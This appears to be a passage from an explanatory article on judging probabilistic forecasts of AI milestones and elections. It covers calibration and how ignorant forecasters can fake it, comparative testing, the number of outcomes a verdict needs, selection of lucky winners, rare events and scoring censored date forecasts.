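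|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-flipper | 50% | 50% | 0.04 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Base rate | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Sorter | 10% | 60% | 0 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Overconfident sorter | 0% | 90% | 0.042 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.192 |
| Reversed sorter | 60% | 10% | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.40 |

The base-rate forecaster and the sorter are both perfectly calibrated, but only the sorter can say which events are likely. The overconfident sorter is the worst calibrated of the first four forecasters, but it still beats the base-rate forecaster because its sorting improves its score more than its overconfidence worsens it. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) uses the base-rate forecaster's score as a benchmark. A forecaster beats this benchmark only if their discrimination is larger than their calibration error.

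The reversed sorter gives higher probabilities to the less likely events, yet it has the same discrimination figure as the sorter. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) warns that Murphy's term, usually called resolution, measures how much the groups differ but not in which direction. The reversal appears in the calibration error, so the two terms have to be read together.

*Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) presents Siegert's more intuitive reading of the breakdown, in which every stated probability is corrected to the frequency with which events given that probability happened. For the overconfident sorter, this means changing 0% to 10% and 90% to 60%, which improves the score from 0.192 to 0.15. The improvement of 0.042 is the calibration error. The discrimination is 0.06, the difference between the corrected score and the base-rate forecaster's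 worse score. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) derives an equivalent breakdown for proper scoring rules other than the Brier score.

Someone who knows nothing about the subject can make this kind of correction, given enough past forecasts. Foster and Hart (2022) prove in *Calibeating* that the correction can even be made as the forecasts come in, by replacing each one with the frequency observed earlier when the forecaster gave the same probability. In the long run, this removes the whole calibration error from the Brier score. No such correction exists for the base-rate forecaster, who put all 100 questions in one group. This is a good reason to care more about discrimination than calibration when choosing whom to listen to, and Foster and Hart conclude that experts should be tested by their Brier scores and not by calibration alone.

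Date distributions have the same weakness. *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts* (2019) compares a weather forecaster who uses only long-term averages with an ideal one who uses current information perfectly. For both, outcomes fall evenly across the percentiles of their forecasts, and the two differ only in how narrow their distributions are. A technology forecaster could give every milestone the same distribution, based on how long past milestones took, and be well calibrated without knowing anything about any of them. But they would need to get the historical pattern right, which is harder for new technologies than for rain.

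### How an ignorant forecaster can become calibrated

A forecaster can become calibrated without even knowing the base rate. Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecasting method exists that becomes calibrated in the long run on any sequence of events, provided the forecaster may choose some forecasts at random.

Forecasters need to choose at random to guarantee calibration. Suppose an opponent controls the weather and makes it rain only when the forecaster gives rain less than a 50% chance. Anyone who forecasts by a fixed rule will then see rain every time they call it unlikely and sunshine every time they call it likely. If the forecaster instead picks randomly between two probabilities, the opponent can't know in advance which one they will pick.

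Foster and Vohra's 2011 survey gives a short version of the proof, which treats forecasting as a game that lasts a fixed number of days. An imaginary opponent called Nature picks the weather and tries to make the forecaster badly calibrated. The forecaster chooses probabilities from a finite list, such as 0%, 10%, 20%, up to 100%.

1. Suppose Nature has to announce its strategy first, including the odds it will use for any random choices. The forecaster can then calculate each day's chance of rain and round it to the nearest figure on the list. Over enough days, the calibration error will be little more than the rounding error.
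2. By the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, announcing first makes no difference in a finite game where one player's loss is the other's gain. Whatever average loss a player can guarantee after hearing the opponent's strategy, they can also guarantee without hearing it, if they are allowed to randomise.
3. So some randomised method keeps the forecaster's expected calibration error small, whatever Nature does.

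This proves that a method exists but doesn't specify it. Foster and Hart (2021) describe one simple enough to run by hand. The forecaster keeps a tally for each probability on the list. Suppose they have forecast 30% on 20 days and it rained on 8 of them, two more than the expected 6. They have also forecast 40% on 20 days and it rained on 7, one fewer than the expected 8. Today they say 30% with probability 1/3 and 40% with probability 2/3.

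If it rains, a forecast of 30% adds to an existing excess, while a forecast of 40% reduces an existing shortfall. The excess is twice as large as the shortfall, but the forecaster is half as likely to say 30% as 40%, so the two effects nearly cancel on average. They also nearly cancel if it stays dry. If some probability on the list has a perfectly balanced tally, the forecaster uses that probability.

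Foster and Hart call the method "backcasting" because the forecaster only tidies up the past record and never looks at the sky. They suggest that we shouldn't be surprised by how many forecasters are well calibrated, since calibration is so easy to achieve, though they don't claim that anyone backcasts deliberately. Switching from the Brier score to another proper scoring rule with bounded scores wouldn't expose such a forecaster. Foster and Hart (2026) prove in *Proper Calibeating* that any method calibrated under the Brier score is also calibrated under all of these rules. The proof doesn't cover the logarithmic score, which is unbounded.

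### Sandroni's extension to other tests

A tester could look for patterns as well as averages. If the weather repeats two dry days and two wet ones forever, someone who always forecasts a 50% chance of rain is calibrated overall, and also on odd and even days separately. But it rains every time two dry days have just passed, so the forecaster would fail a check on those days. Foster and Vohra report that adding more checks of this kind does not solve the problem, because a forecaster can eventually satisfy every check that a computer program could carry out, all at once.

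Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, showed that other tests have the same problem as calibration. If a test ends after a finite number of days and a forecaster who knows the true probabilities is very likely to pass it, then a forecaster who knows only the test can pass it with at least the same probability, whatever the sequence of outcomes. The proof uses a game like Foster and Vohra's, except that the forecaster tries to pass the test instead of keeping calibration error low.

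A one-day test shows why. Suppose the tester may wrongly fail a correct forecaster no more than 5% of the time. If the true chance of rain is 50%, failing the forecast "50%" when it rains would be a mistake half the time, and so would failing it when it stays dry. The tester therefore has to pass "50%" in either case, so an ignorant forecaster can pass by saying it. A longer test gives the tester more evidence but also gives the ignorant forecaster more chances to adapt.

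Keeping the test secret may not help, because a forecaster can treat a secret test as a random choice among known ones. The tester also can't set a passing Brier or logarithmic score without knowing how predictable the events are.

### Telling knowledge from ignorance

Each of these results depends on assumptions, and several economists have recovered a useful test by dropping one of them. The most practical approach is to test several forecasters together.

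Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, show that if one of two forecasters knows the true probabilities, a tester can identify which one within a fixed number of periods. The tester starts with even odds and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio after each outcome. An ignorant forecaster can pass this test only by giving probabilities close to the true ones nearly all the time, and then believing those probabilities does little harm.

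For example, suppose a coin toss each day decides whether the chance of rain is 90% or 10%, and only one forecaster sees the toss. The other forecaster says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, and Sandroni's tester would have to pass both. But the likelihood ratio typically grows by a factor of about 1.45 a day in favour of the forecaster who sees the toss, reaching about 40 to 1 after ten days. The other forecaster could treat the toss and the weather as a single 50% chance only as long as nobody else knew how the coin had landed.

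Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, extend the calibration test to compare forecasters. They look at the occasions when, for example, one forecaster says 40% and the other says 30%, and check how often the event then happens. The frequency can't match both forecasts, so if this disagreement keeps recurring, at least one forecaster will fail. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities is certain to pass in the long run, while an ignorant one will fail in all but a set of cases that is small in a technical sense.

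Comparing forecasters works less well if none of them knows the truth, which matters for technology forecasts because even the best-informed forecaster may be badly wrong. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's test can't detect when both forecasters are bluffing, since it only picks the better of the two. Two ignorant forecasters will rarely both pass Feinberg and Stewart's stricter version, as long as they don't coordinate their random choices, but it also fails some forecasters who do know the truth.

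Another approach is to restrict the theories that forecasters may hold. *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2010) considers only theories whose unknown quantities a forecaster could learn from data. Forecasters must name a date by which they will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction about future frequencies. An informed forecaster will pass this test and an ignorant one can't be sure of passing, but the paper shows that no such test is possible without the restriction. In *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing* (Stewart, 2009), the tester starts with their own beliefs and compares the expert's forecasts with them. This can separate informed experts from ignorant ones in most cases, but it may reject an informed expert when the tester would soon have learned the true probabilities anyway.

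A tester can also ask for more than a list of forecasts. In *A nonmanipulable test*, Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) construct a test that an ignorant forecaster can't cheat, but according to Foster and Vohra's survey, it uses the forecaster's entire method, including what they would have predicted if events had gone differently. The survey also describes a test by Lance Fortnow and Vohra that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by quickly factoring large numbers, which is thought to be infeasible in general. A strategy for passing a test without knowledge may therefore exist but require too much computation to use.

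### What one-off milestones lack

This theory assumes a long sequence of forecasts with feedback after each one. The backcaster has to know whether it rained yesterday before choosing today's forecast, and has to use each probability many times. Someone who publishes date distributions for ten technologies in 2025 may not see the first arrive until 2028, when the other nine forecasts are already on record. They can't use Foster and Hart's method to fake a good record, so good calibration over ten such forecasts would be somewhat more impressive than over ten daily rain forecasts.

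Cruder tricks, however, need no feedback. A forecaster who has to give 80% intervals for ten milestones can run eight of them from today to the end of time and the other two from today to tomorrow. About eight of the ten will contain the arrival date. For yes-or-no questions, the forecaster can toss a coin for each event to choose between asking if it will happen and asking if it won't, then answer 50%. Both tricks give good calibration on average but no information. The interval score would penalise these intervals, and Murphy's breakdown would show that the coin-tosser has no discrimination.

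Short track records also limit the remedies. Feinberg and Stewart's test requires the same pair of forecasts to recur many times, but two people forecasting the arrival of one technology disagree about it only once. We can still calculate a likelihood ratio from that one arrival, though it may be only 3 to 1.

Calibration can't be calculated from one arrival. Foster and Vohra call the intuitive definition of calibration "meaningless when no forecast is ever repeated". If the invented milestone arrives at the end of 2026, that date will be at the narrow forecaster's 40th percentile, the wide forecaster's 13th and the late forecaster's 3rd. That looks bad for the late forecaster, but calibration depends on how evenly percentiles are spread, and a single percentile has no spread, so none of the three is well or badly calibrated on this milestone.

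To say anything about their calibration, we have to pool the milestone with others, and the result can depend on which ones we choose. Suppose a forecaster has published distributions for five milestones in software and five in robotics, and all ten have arrived:

| Field | Percentiles at which the milestones arrived |
|---|---|
| Software | 5, 12, 27, 38, 46 |
| Robotics | 57, 66, 74, 88, 96 |

One can call the forecasts perfectly calibrated overall, because the percentiles of the ten results are spread evenly, with two in each fifth of the range. But every software milestone came before the forecaster's median date and every robotics milestone came after it, so a critic could say the forecasts were too late for software and too early for robotics.

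Evaluators should therefore choose groups that suit the forecast they want to judge, and do so before they see the percentiles. The five software milestones are the most relevant record for judging the forecaster's next software date, though using them alone halves the number of results. The choice is much less clear for a date that depends on both fields, such as the arrival of robots that can do most physical work, because the errors in the two fields might cancel out or the slower field might decide the date.

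## How many outcomes a verdict needs

Halving the number of results is a serious loss because a forecaster's average score depends on luck as well as judgement, and the effect of luck shrinks slowly as results accumulate. The number of results needed to tell two forecasters apart depends mainly on how far apart their probabilities are.

### Sixty per cent against fifty

Suppose a forecaster answers a series of independent yes-or-no questions with "60%", and each event really does have a 60% chance. A hedger answers "50%" every time. On the Brier score, the forecaster gains 0.09 on the hedger when the event happens (0.16 against 0.25) and loses 0.11 when it doesn't (0.36 against 0.25). We can work out how many questions the better forecaster needs in four steps:

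1. The average gain per question is 0.6 × 0.09 − 0.4 × 0.11 = 0.01.
2. The two possible results are 0.20 apart, so the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 0.20 × √(0.6 × 0.4), or about 0.098.
3. Over n questions, the expected lead grows to 0.01n, while its standard deviation grows only to 0.098√n.
4. A bell-shaped quantity has a 95% chance of being above zero if its average is 1.645 standard deviations above zero. Setting 0.01n equal to 1.645 × 0.098√n gives √n ≈ 16.1, so n is about 260.

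After ten questions, the better forecaster has only a 63% chance of being ahead, and after 100 the chance is still only about 82%.

The same steps work for any true probability p and any rival who is off by d:

n ≈ 2.7 × 4p(1 − p) / d²

Because d is squared, halving the gap quadruples the number of questions needed. A forecaster who correctly says 60% needs more than 1,000 questions against a rival who says 55%. Larger gaps require far fewer. If the events are 90% likely and the forecaster says so, about seven questions are enough against a rival who says 50%.

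Being ahead is also a lenient standard, because one of two equally good forecasters will usually be ahead by luck. A stricter evaluator might require a lead that is statistically significant at the 5% level. The 60% forecaster needs about 750 questions to have an 80% chance of such a lead over the hedger.

Simulations with more varied questions give similar results. Metaculus' *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* pitted a perfect forecaster, who always reported the true probability, against others whose probabilities contained random errors. Over 50 questions, the worst of them beat the perfect forecaster about 8% of the time, and one with half as much error won about 24% of the time. Even with 100 questions and a fairly large difference in skill, a significance test detected the difference in fewer than half of the simulations. When a commenter asked whether anyone should care about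 a difference too small to show up in 100 questions, the reply was that being off by 10 percentage points does matter. An error of that size can matter, for example, to an insurer that bases its prices on the forecasts.

Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated contests of 100 questions whose true probabilities ranged from 5% to 95%. A forecaster who was typically off by 10 points won 78% of contests against one who was off by 15 points, and 92% against one who was off by 20.

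### Centuries of elections

Few forecasters of major events answer 100 comparable questions. In *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) examined this problem for presidential elections, which happen every four years. They first compared how many elections a forecaster and a pundit who flips a coin would each call correctly. They assumed that the forecaster's skill stays constant, that the pundit doesn't know the forecast, and that elections are independent. All three assumptions make the forecaster's skill easier to detect.

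| Forecaster calls the winner correctly | Elections needed to be ahead of the coin-flipper with 95% probability | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 95% of the time | 6 | 24 |
| 85% | 12 | 48 |
| 75% | 24 | 96 |
| 65% | 65 | 260 |
| 55% | 559 | 2,236 |

The 75% row matches FiveThirtyEight's record of three correct winners in four elections.

They then tested probabilities, giving the favourite an 89% chance in every election. This was FiveThirtyEight's final figure for Joe Biden in 2020. A perfectly calibrated forecaster, who says 89% each time, needs 28 years to be ahead of a rival who always says 50%, 204 years if the rival says 75%, and 2,588 years if the rival says 85%. The last figure is 647 elections. The formula above gives about 660, so the number is large because the gap is only four percentage points, not because of anything peculiar to elections.

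An obvious reply is that each presidential election is also a set of state elections, which should supply many more results. Grimmer and colleagues tested this by treating FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model as the truth and drawing thousands of years of election maps from it. They counted how many elections it would take to tell the model's own forecast from four others:

| Competing forecast | Scored on each state (Brier score) | Scored on the national electoral vote (squared error) |
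|---|---|---|
| FiveThirtyEight's 2016 forecast | 14 | 29 |
| The Cycle | 17 | 529 |
| The Economist | 21 | 302 |
| PredictIt | 22 | 33 |

Counting state results cuts the wait for a verdict on The Economist's forecast from about 1,200 years to 84. That is still longer than most careers, and the simulation assumes that the same race repeats under the same conditions. A forecaster can also do better across all the states but worse at predicting who becomes president, since mistakes in a few large swing states matter far more than mistakes elsewhere.

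Grimmer and colleagues also estimate the time needed when forecasts are scored by absolute error in electoral votes. It is longer still, at more than 4,000 years for The Economist. That figure deserves less weight because the supposedly perfect forecaster in the simulation reports the mean number of electoral votes, while the median is the forecast that minimizes expected absolute error.

### Forty milestones worth three

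Fifty-one results per election help less than one might expect because forecasting errors tend to occur together. If polls understate a candidate's support in Wisconsin, they probably do so in Michigan too. Grimmer and colleagues express this with a formula for the variance of a forecaster's measured accuracy, which is the square of its standard deviation:

Variance = σ²(1 − ρ)/(N × T) + σ²ρ/T

Here N is the number of results per election, T is the number of elections, σ² is the variance of a single right-or-wrong result, and ρ is the correlation between any two results in the same election. Adding states shrinks the first term but not the second, which shrinks only as more elections take place.

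We can apply the formula to AI by treating all milestones reached under the same conditions as one election. Suppose a forecaster has made predictions about 40 milestones and the correlation between any two results is 0.3. With T equal to 1, the variance is σ² × (0.7/40 + 0.3), or about 0.32σ². Three independent results would have a variance of 0.33σ², so the 40 milestones are worth about three. This is their **effective sample size**, the number of independent outcomes that would carry as much information. In general it is N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ), which gives:

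| Correlation between results | 10 milestones | 40 milestones | 400 milestones | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 40 | 400 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 8.2 | 9.8 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

If the outcomes of different milestones have a pairwise correlation of 0.3, going from 40 milestones to 400 adds almost no evidence about a forecaster's accuracy. Ten milestones in unrelated fields would provide more evidence than 400 correlated ones.

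The 0.3 is an assumption, and it could be too low. The research group Epoch AI compared AI models' scores on pairs of benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.68 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.79 for benchmarks in different ones. These are correlations between models' scores, not between forecasters' errors, and they are high partly because newer models trained with more computing power do better at nearly everything. But forecasters can misjudge that shared cause, and someone who underestimates the growth of computing power will probably predict dates that are too late for progress in coding, mathematics and office work.

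Track records in AI forecasting are often shorter than 40 questions. A survey that invited forecasts of AI progress in 2025 had eleven, according to the AI blog Planned Obsolescence. Five were about benchmarks, four about the risk categories in OpenAI's safety framework, one about revenue and one about public attention to AI. On eleven independent yes-or-no questions, the forecaster who correctly says 60% has only a 53% chance of beating the hedger, and correlation between the questions would make the result even less informative.

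When we compare two forecasters, however, the correlation that matters is between the differences in their scores on different milestones. If an unexpected chip shortage hurts both scores equally on every milestone, its effect cancels out. It doesn't cancel if one forecaster expected faster progress than the other on every milestone, which is the usual disagreement about AI.

### Replies to Grimmer and colleagues

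Grimmer and colleagues published their working paper in August 2024. The statistician Andrew Gelman, who helps The Economist with its election forecasts, replied in *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024). He accepted the calculations but thought the comparison with a coin-flipper was misleading because it was based only on who won. Forecasters also predict the margin, and nobody who predicted margins would have called the landslides of 1984 or 1996 toss-ups.

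Grimmer and colleagues replied that a forecaster who had started in 1980 and was right 85% of the time would need until 2028 to be told apart from the coin-flipper. They added that a pundit who recognised the obvious landslides would be even harder to beat. Gelman answered that this still ignored the margins. Elliott Morris of FiveThirtyEight, whom Gelman quotes, suggested replacing the coin-flipper with a tougher opponent, a pundit who expects each state to vote roughly as it did last time. This is a better test, because a coin-flipper gets even Wyoming wrong half the time and beating one is little evidence of skill.

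The two sides agree on the harder question, whether reasonable election forecasts can be ranked by accuracy alone. Gelman thinks nobody will ever have enough data to do it. In *Why forecast an election that's too close to call?* (2024), published in Nature, he wrote that past results can rule out extremely overconfident forecasts, such as those that gave Hillary Clinton a 99% chance in 2016, but that separating forecasts within reasonable bounds could take hundreds of years.

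Berry (2024) rejects even that in *It Is Possible to Evaluate Presidential Forecasts in Less than Millennia*, arguing that several statistical methods can evaluate election forecasts in a reasonable time and that key forecasts which have survived many elections are probably informative. But survival is weaker evidence if there were many forecasts at first and people stopped following the ones that failed.

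Evaluators can also learn more from each election by using more of what forecasters publish. *Political Prediction and the Wisdom of Crowds* compares three models and a prediction market on 41 outcomes from November 2024, including the presidency, 15 competitive states and 24 races for Congress. It measures each model by the money a trader who believed it would have made, rather than by its average daily Brier score. This method uses every change in a forecast during the campaign. But all 41 outcomes were decided in the same election, so a polling error that favoured one party could have made the same trader money in many races at once.

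### Errors that show up quickly

Some verdicts need only a few outcomes. We can find which ones by calculating how fast the likelihood ratio grows on average when one forecaster is right. This is easiest with the logarithmic score, because each point of difference in that score doubles the ratio.

Suppose the wide forecaster is right to give each range 20%, and each of the three invented forecasters repeats their own probabilities for several other independent milestones. All five ranges are then equally likely, so the narrow forecaster's expected logarithmic score is the average of their scores for the five ranges, 3.47. The wide forecaster always scores 2.32, and so gains 1.15 points per milestone on average. Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to 4.32 points, because 2 to the power of 4.32 is 20. Dividing 4.32 by 1.15 gives 3.8, so about four milestones are enough to reach those odds.

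The late forecaster's average over the five ranges is 2.69, only 0.37 worse than the wide forecaster's score. If the wide forecaster is right, it therefore takes about twelve milestones (4.32 divided by 0.37) to reach 20 to 1 against the late forecaster. It takes about a third as many against the narrow forecaster, who gave the last two ranges only 4% and 1%, while the wide forecaster gave them 40% in total. If the narrow forecaster is right, it takes five or six milestones to reach 20 to 1 against the wide forecaster.

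These are averages on a logarithmic scale, and actual results can differ from them by chance. Even if the wide forecaster is right, the narrow forecaster has an 11% chance of being ahead after four milestones. We also can't score a milestone until we know which range it falls in, which for some could take until the end of 2050.

A series of yes-or-no questions shows the effect of overconfidence more plainly. If each event is 70% likely, the number of questions needed for expected odds of 20 to 1 in favour of someone who says 70% is:

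| What the rival says | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | about 139 |
| 80% | about 106 |
| 90% | about 20 |
| 99% | about 4 |

This supports Gelman's distinction. A few surprises are enough to discredit forecasters who keep saying 99%, but forecasters whose probabilities are off by 10 points can continue that way for a whole career without anyone being able to prove it from their record.

His advice to score margins also reduces the number of questions needed, by an amount that depends on the yes-or-no threshold used otherwise. Suppose two forecasters predict AI scores on independent benchmarks, both using bell-shaped distributions with a standard deviation of 10 points. One distribution is correctly centred at 60, the other at 65. If we score them on the actual results, about 24 benchmarks give expected odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the correct forecaster. If we record only whether each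 result was above 60, we need about 38. If we record only whether it was above 80, which rarely happens, we need about 146. A forecaster who wants to be judged soon should therefore publish a distribution for the score itself, or at least choose a threshold near the middle of that distribution.

### Lucky winners

All these calculations assume that we chose the forecasters before seeing their results. In practice people often start with someone who has just been right and look back at their record.

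Suppose 1,000 people guess the answers to ten questions, each as unpredictable as a coin flip. Each person has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right. The chance that nobody does is (1,023/1,024)^1,000, or about 38%. That leaves a 62% chance that at least one person has a perfect record, which would look extraordinary to anyone who ignored the other guessers.

The problem remains even if some of the 1,000 are experts. If ten of them can answer such questions correctly 80% of the time, we should expect about 1.07 perfect records among the experts and 0.97 among the 990 guessers. A perfect record would be only slightly more likely to belong to an expert than to a guesser.

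Large contests can favour weaker forecasters. Aldous simulated a contest with 300 entrants and 100 questions, in which the typical error ranged from zero for the best entrant to 30 percentage points for the worst. The winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate entrant, and the very best entrants never won.

This is because the best entrants give nearly the same probabilities and get nearly the same score. Suppose every event has a true probability of 50%. A perfect forecaster's squared errors over 100 questions add up to exactly 25. Someone who randomly says 40% or 60% on each question has a worse expected total of 26, but the standard deviation is about 1, so they have around a 15% chance of beating the perfect forecaster. Among hundreds of such people, a few will happen to err toward the actual outcome often enough to finish well ahead.

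The result depends on some forecasters being almost perfect. When Aldous made everyone less accurate, with typical errors from 15 to 45 percentage points, the better forecasters became more likely to win, though less reliably than one might guess. He also assumed that entrants make independent errors, which he admitted is unrealistic because people who read the same evidence tend to be wrong in the same direction. Even the best AI forecasters are probably far from the true probabilities, so the contest with less accurate entrants is the closer comparison for AI.

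The remedy is to test the winners again on new questions. A guesser who got ten answers right should expect to get five of the next ten, and an expert like the one above should expect to get eight. Tetlock's forecasting tournaments included a similar test, in which each year's top performers joined elite teams. The members of those teams stayed accurate two years in a row, which would be very unlikely if they had only been lucky. Someone known for one correct forecast about AI has not been through such a test, and readers rarely know how many other forecasters were forgotten.

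### Rare events

A track record can also mislead when the event is rare. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023), Nuño Sempere imagines a world with a 2% chance each year of a pandemic or other great catastrophe. The first one takes 50 years on average to occur. Until it does, people who say "2%" every year have a worse record than people who say "0%".

On the Brier score, the correct forecaster falls behind the 0% forecaster by only 0.0004 in each quiet year, but can't catch up until a catastrophe happens. There is an 82% chance that ten years will pass without one, and a 50% chance that 34 years will, so the 0% forecaster will probably lead for most of a career. When a catastrophe does happen, the correct forecaster gains 0.0396, which is enough to take the lead if fewer than 99 quiet years have passed. The logarithmic score gives the 0% forecaster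 an infinite penalty, but only once the catastrophe happens.

Choosing between two sensible figures takes far longer. If the true chance is 2% a year, a forecaster who says 2% would need about 765 years of results to reach expected odds of 20 to 1 over one who says 1%. A record of a few decades can't settle that disagreement, even though one forecaster thinks the danger is twice as great.

Forecasters may also be drawn to predicting "no change" for technology, since most things don't happen in any given year. Sempere worries that people who practise on short-term questions learn that events move more slowly than expected, then apply that lesson to questions where it fails. For the worst outcomes, such as AI permanently taking control from humanity, they would discover the error too late for a correction to help.

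After a rare event, the bias is reversed, because people look for whoever predicted it. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) simulated 10,000 forecasts of a quantity with a standard deviation of 1. One forecaster made the best possible use of the available information. An "extremist" had the same information but added 2.5 to every forecast.

| Forecaster | Average squared error, all cases | Average squared error, highest 5% of outcomes |
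|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist was about ten times worse over all cases, yet anyone who looked only at the extreme outcomes would have preferred that forecaster. Lerch and colleagues point to the economists who became famous for predicting the financial crisis of 2007–08. They advise against sorting cases by what happened. Evaluators can safely sort them by what the forecaster said, as a calibration check does, or use scoring rules that give extra weight to extreme outcomes without rewarding exaggeration.

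Real forecasters show the same pattern. Denrell and Fang (2010) found in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement, both in laboratory experiments and in the Wall Street Journal's survey of economists. The economists who had won by going against the consensus were the worst forecasters over the long term, according to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*. One of them, Sung Won Sohn, correctly predicted high inflation when most others expected it to be low, and credited a visit to a jeans manufacturer that couldn't keep up with demand. He had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two preceding periods.

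If an AI breakthrough arrives years ahead of the consensus, someone who predicted it deserves credit for that forecast, but a reader should also ask how many other breakthroughs that person predicted that did not arrive by the dates given.

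## Scoring a forecast before its date range has run out

Many of the milestones for which forecasters have published dates have not arrived, and some may not for decades. The wide forecaster's distribution runs past 2050, so it can't get a final score before then unless the milestone arrives first. A date forecast judged before its milestone arrives, when we know only that the date is later than today, is a **censored forecast**. The term comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with the time until an event such as a death or a machine's failure. Rindt, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks*, give the example of a patient who is still alive when a medical study ends. The researchers know that the patient survived at least that long, but not how much longer.

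We can still judge the forecast, because every date distribution gives a probability to "not by now". It is 100% minus the height of the cumulative curve on that day. For the three invented forecasters, the probabilities and likelihood ratios are:

| Not arrived by the end of | Narrow | Wide | Late | Wide ÷ narrow | Late ÷ narrow | Late ÷ wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 40% | 80% | 95% | 2 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
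| 2030 | 15% | 60% | 85% | 4 | 5.7 | 1.4 |
| 2035 | 5% | 40% | 70% | 8 | 14 | 1.75 |
| 2050 | 1% | 20% | 30% | 20 | 30 | 1.5 |

Each row covers the whole period since 2025. The ratio of 5.7 for 2030 already includes the 2.4 for 2027, so multiplying the two would count the same three years twice.

### Why arrival says more than non-arrival

The narrow forecaster gave the milestone a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and the late forecaster gave it 5%. If it arrives by then, the result favours the narrow forecaster by 12 to 1, the ratio of those two probabilities. If it doesn't, the result favours the late forecaster by only 2.4 to 1, because the narrow forecaster still gave non-arrival a 40% chance. Even a rival who was certain of non-arrival, and right, would beat the narrow forecaster by only 2.5 to 1, whereas a rival who was certain of arrival, and right, would beat the late forecaster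 by 20 to 1.

This is fair to the late forecaster. If their probabilities are right, they have a 95% chance of a small win and a 5% chance of a large loss. Someone who bet a dollar on the narrow forecaster's probabilities at the late forecaster's odds would end up with $12 in 5% of cases and 42 cents in the other 95%, which averages out to the dollar they bet.

Evidence against early dates accumulates slowly. If each forecast spreads its probability evenly across its range, one year without the milestone favors the late forecast over the narrow one by 1.2 to 1, and two years favor it by 1.6 to 1. A critic who declares the narrow forecast refuted at the end of 2026 is relying on an outcome that had a 60% chance under that forecast.

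The late and wide forecasters are much harder to tell apart. After eleven years without the milestone, the odds favor the late forecaster by only 1.75 to 1. If each forecaster gave these same probabilities for many independent milestones, and the late forecaster was right, it would take about 32 milestones to reach expected odds of 20 to 1 by the end of 2027. It would take 19 to reach them by the end of 2030, and about 14 by the end of 2035.

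An interim lead can also shrink or pass to another forecaster. At the end of 2030 the late forecaster is ahead of the narrow one by 5.7 to 1, but if the milestone then arrives in 2033, the lead falls to 1.5 to 1 and the wide forecaster overtakes them both. Years without the milestone do not always favour the forecaster who expected it later. The late forecaster's lead over the wide one shrinks if the milestone does not arrive between 2035 and 2050, because the late forecaster gave those years a 40% probability and the wide forecaster gave them 20%.

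### Scores that allow for missing dates

The logarithmic score needs only one extra term. If the milestone has arrived, the score is −log₂ of the probability given to the range in which it arrived, as before. If it hasn't, the score is −log₂ of the probability given to "not by now". For exact dates, this becomes

−log₂ f(t) if the milestone arrived at time t

−log₂ S(c) if it had not arrived by the cut-off c

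where f is the forecaster's probability density, which measures how much probability they put near each moment, and S(c) is the probability they gave to arrival after c.

Evaluators can instead use the Brier score at a fixed date, by treating "will it have arrived by the end of 2027?" as a yes-or-no question. The two scores for each forecaster are:

| At the end of 2027 | Log, arrived | Log, not arrived | Brier, arrived | Brier, not arrived |
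|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.74 | 1.32 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Wide | 2.32 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Late | 4.32 | 0.07 | 0.90 | 0.003 |

Rindt and colleagues prove that the logarithmic version is proper. If the cut-off is fixed, "after the cut-off" is one more possible outcome in an ordinary logarithmic score, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting honestly. Since this is true for every possible cut-off, it remains true on average when nobody knows in advance when observation will stop.

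The proof assumes that, given what the forecaster knows about the milestone, the cut-off is independent of the arrival date. A review date fixed in advance meets this condition. The condition fails if companies stop publishing results when they get close to a milestone. Many milestones that were about to be reached would then be recorded as "not by now", and forecasters who expected them late would score better than they should.

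The Brier score needs stronger assumptions when evaluators lose track of some milestones before the chosen date. The usual correction gives extra weight to the milestones still under observation. If half of all milestones are still under observation at the end of 2027, each one that has not arrived counts double, to stand in for another that dropped out. According to Rindt and colleagues, the corrected score is proper if dropping out is unrelated to a milestone's known features and the evaluator has estimated the drop-out rate correctly. It can fail if, for example, people stop tracking robotics milestones sooner than software ones. In Rindt and colleagues' counterexample, the true distribution got a Brier score of 0.220 and a false one got a better, lower score of 0.204. The logarithmic score correctly ranked the true distribution higher.

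If everyone can observe a milestone until the review date, the Brier score at that date is proper without such weighting.

Some natural-looking scores are not proper even then. One version of the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) for censored data stops counting at the cut-off if the event has not happened by then, but continues past it if the event has. Suppose a forecaster thinks a milestone will arrive within four years, with every moment equally likely, and knows that observation will end after two. Their honest cumulative probability at two years is 50%. If they instead report 100% from that point onwards, their score does not change if the milestone has not arrived by the cut-off, and improves by about 0.17 years if it has. The remedy is again to stop counting at the same date in both cases.

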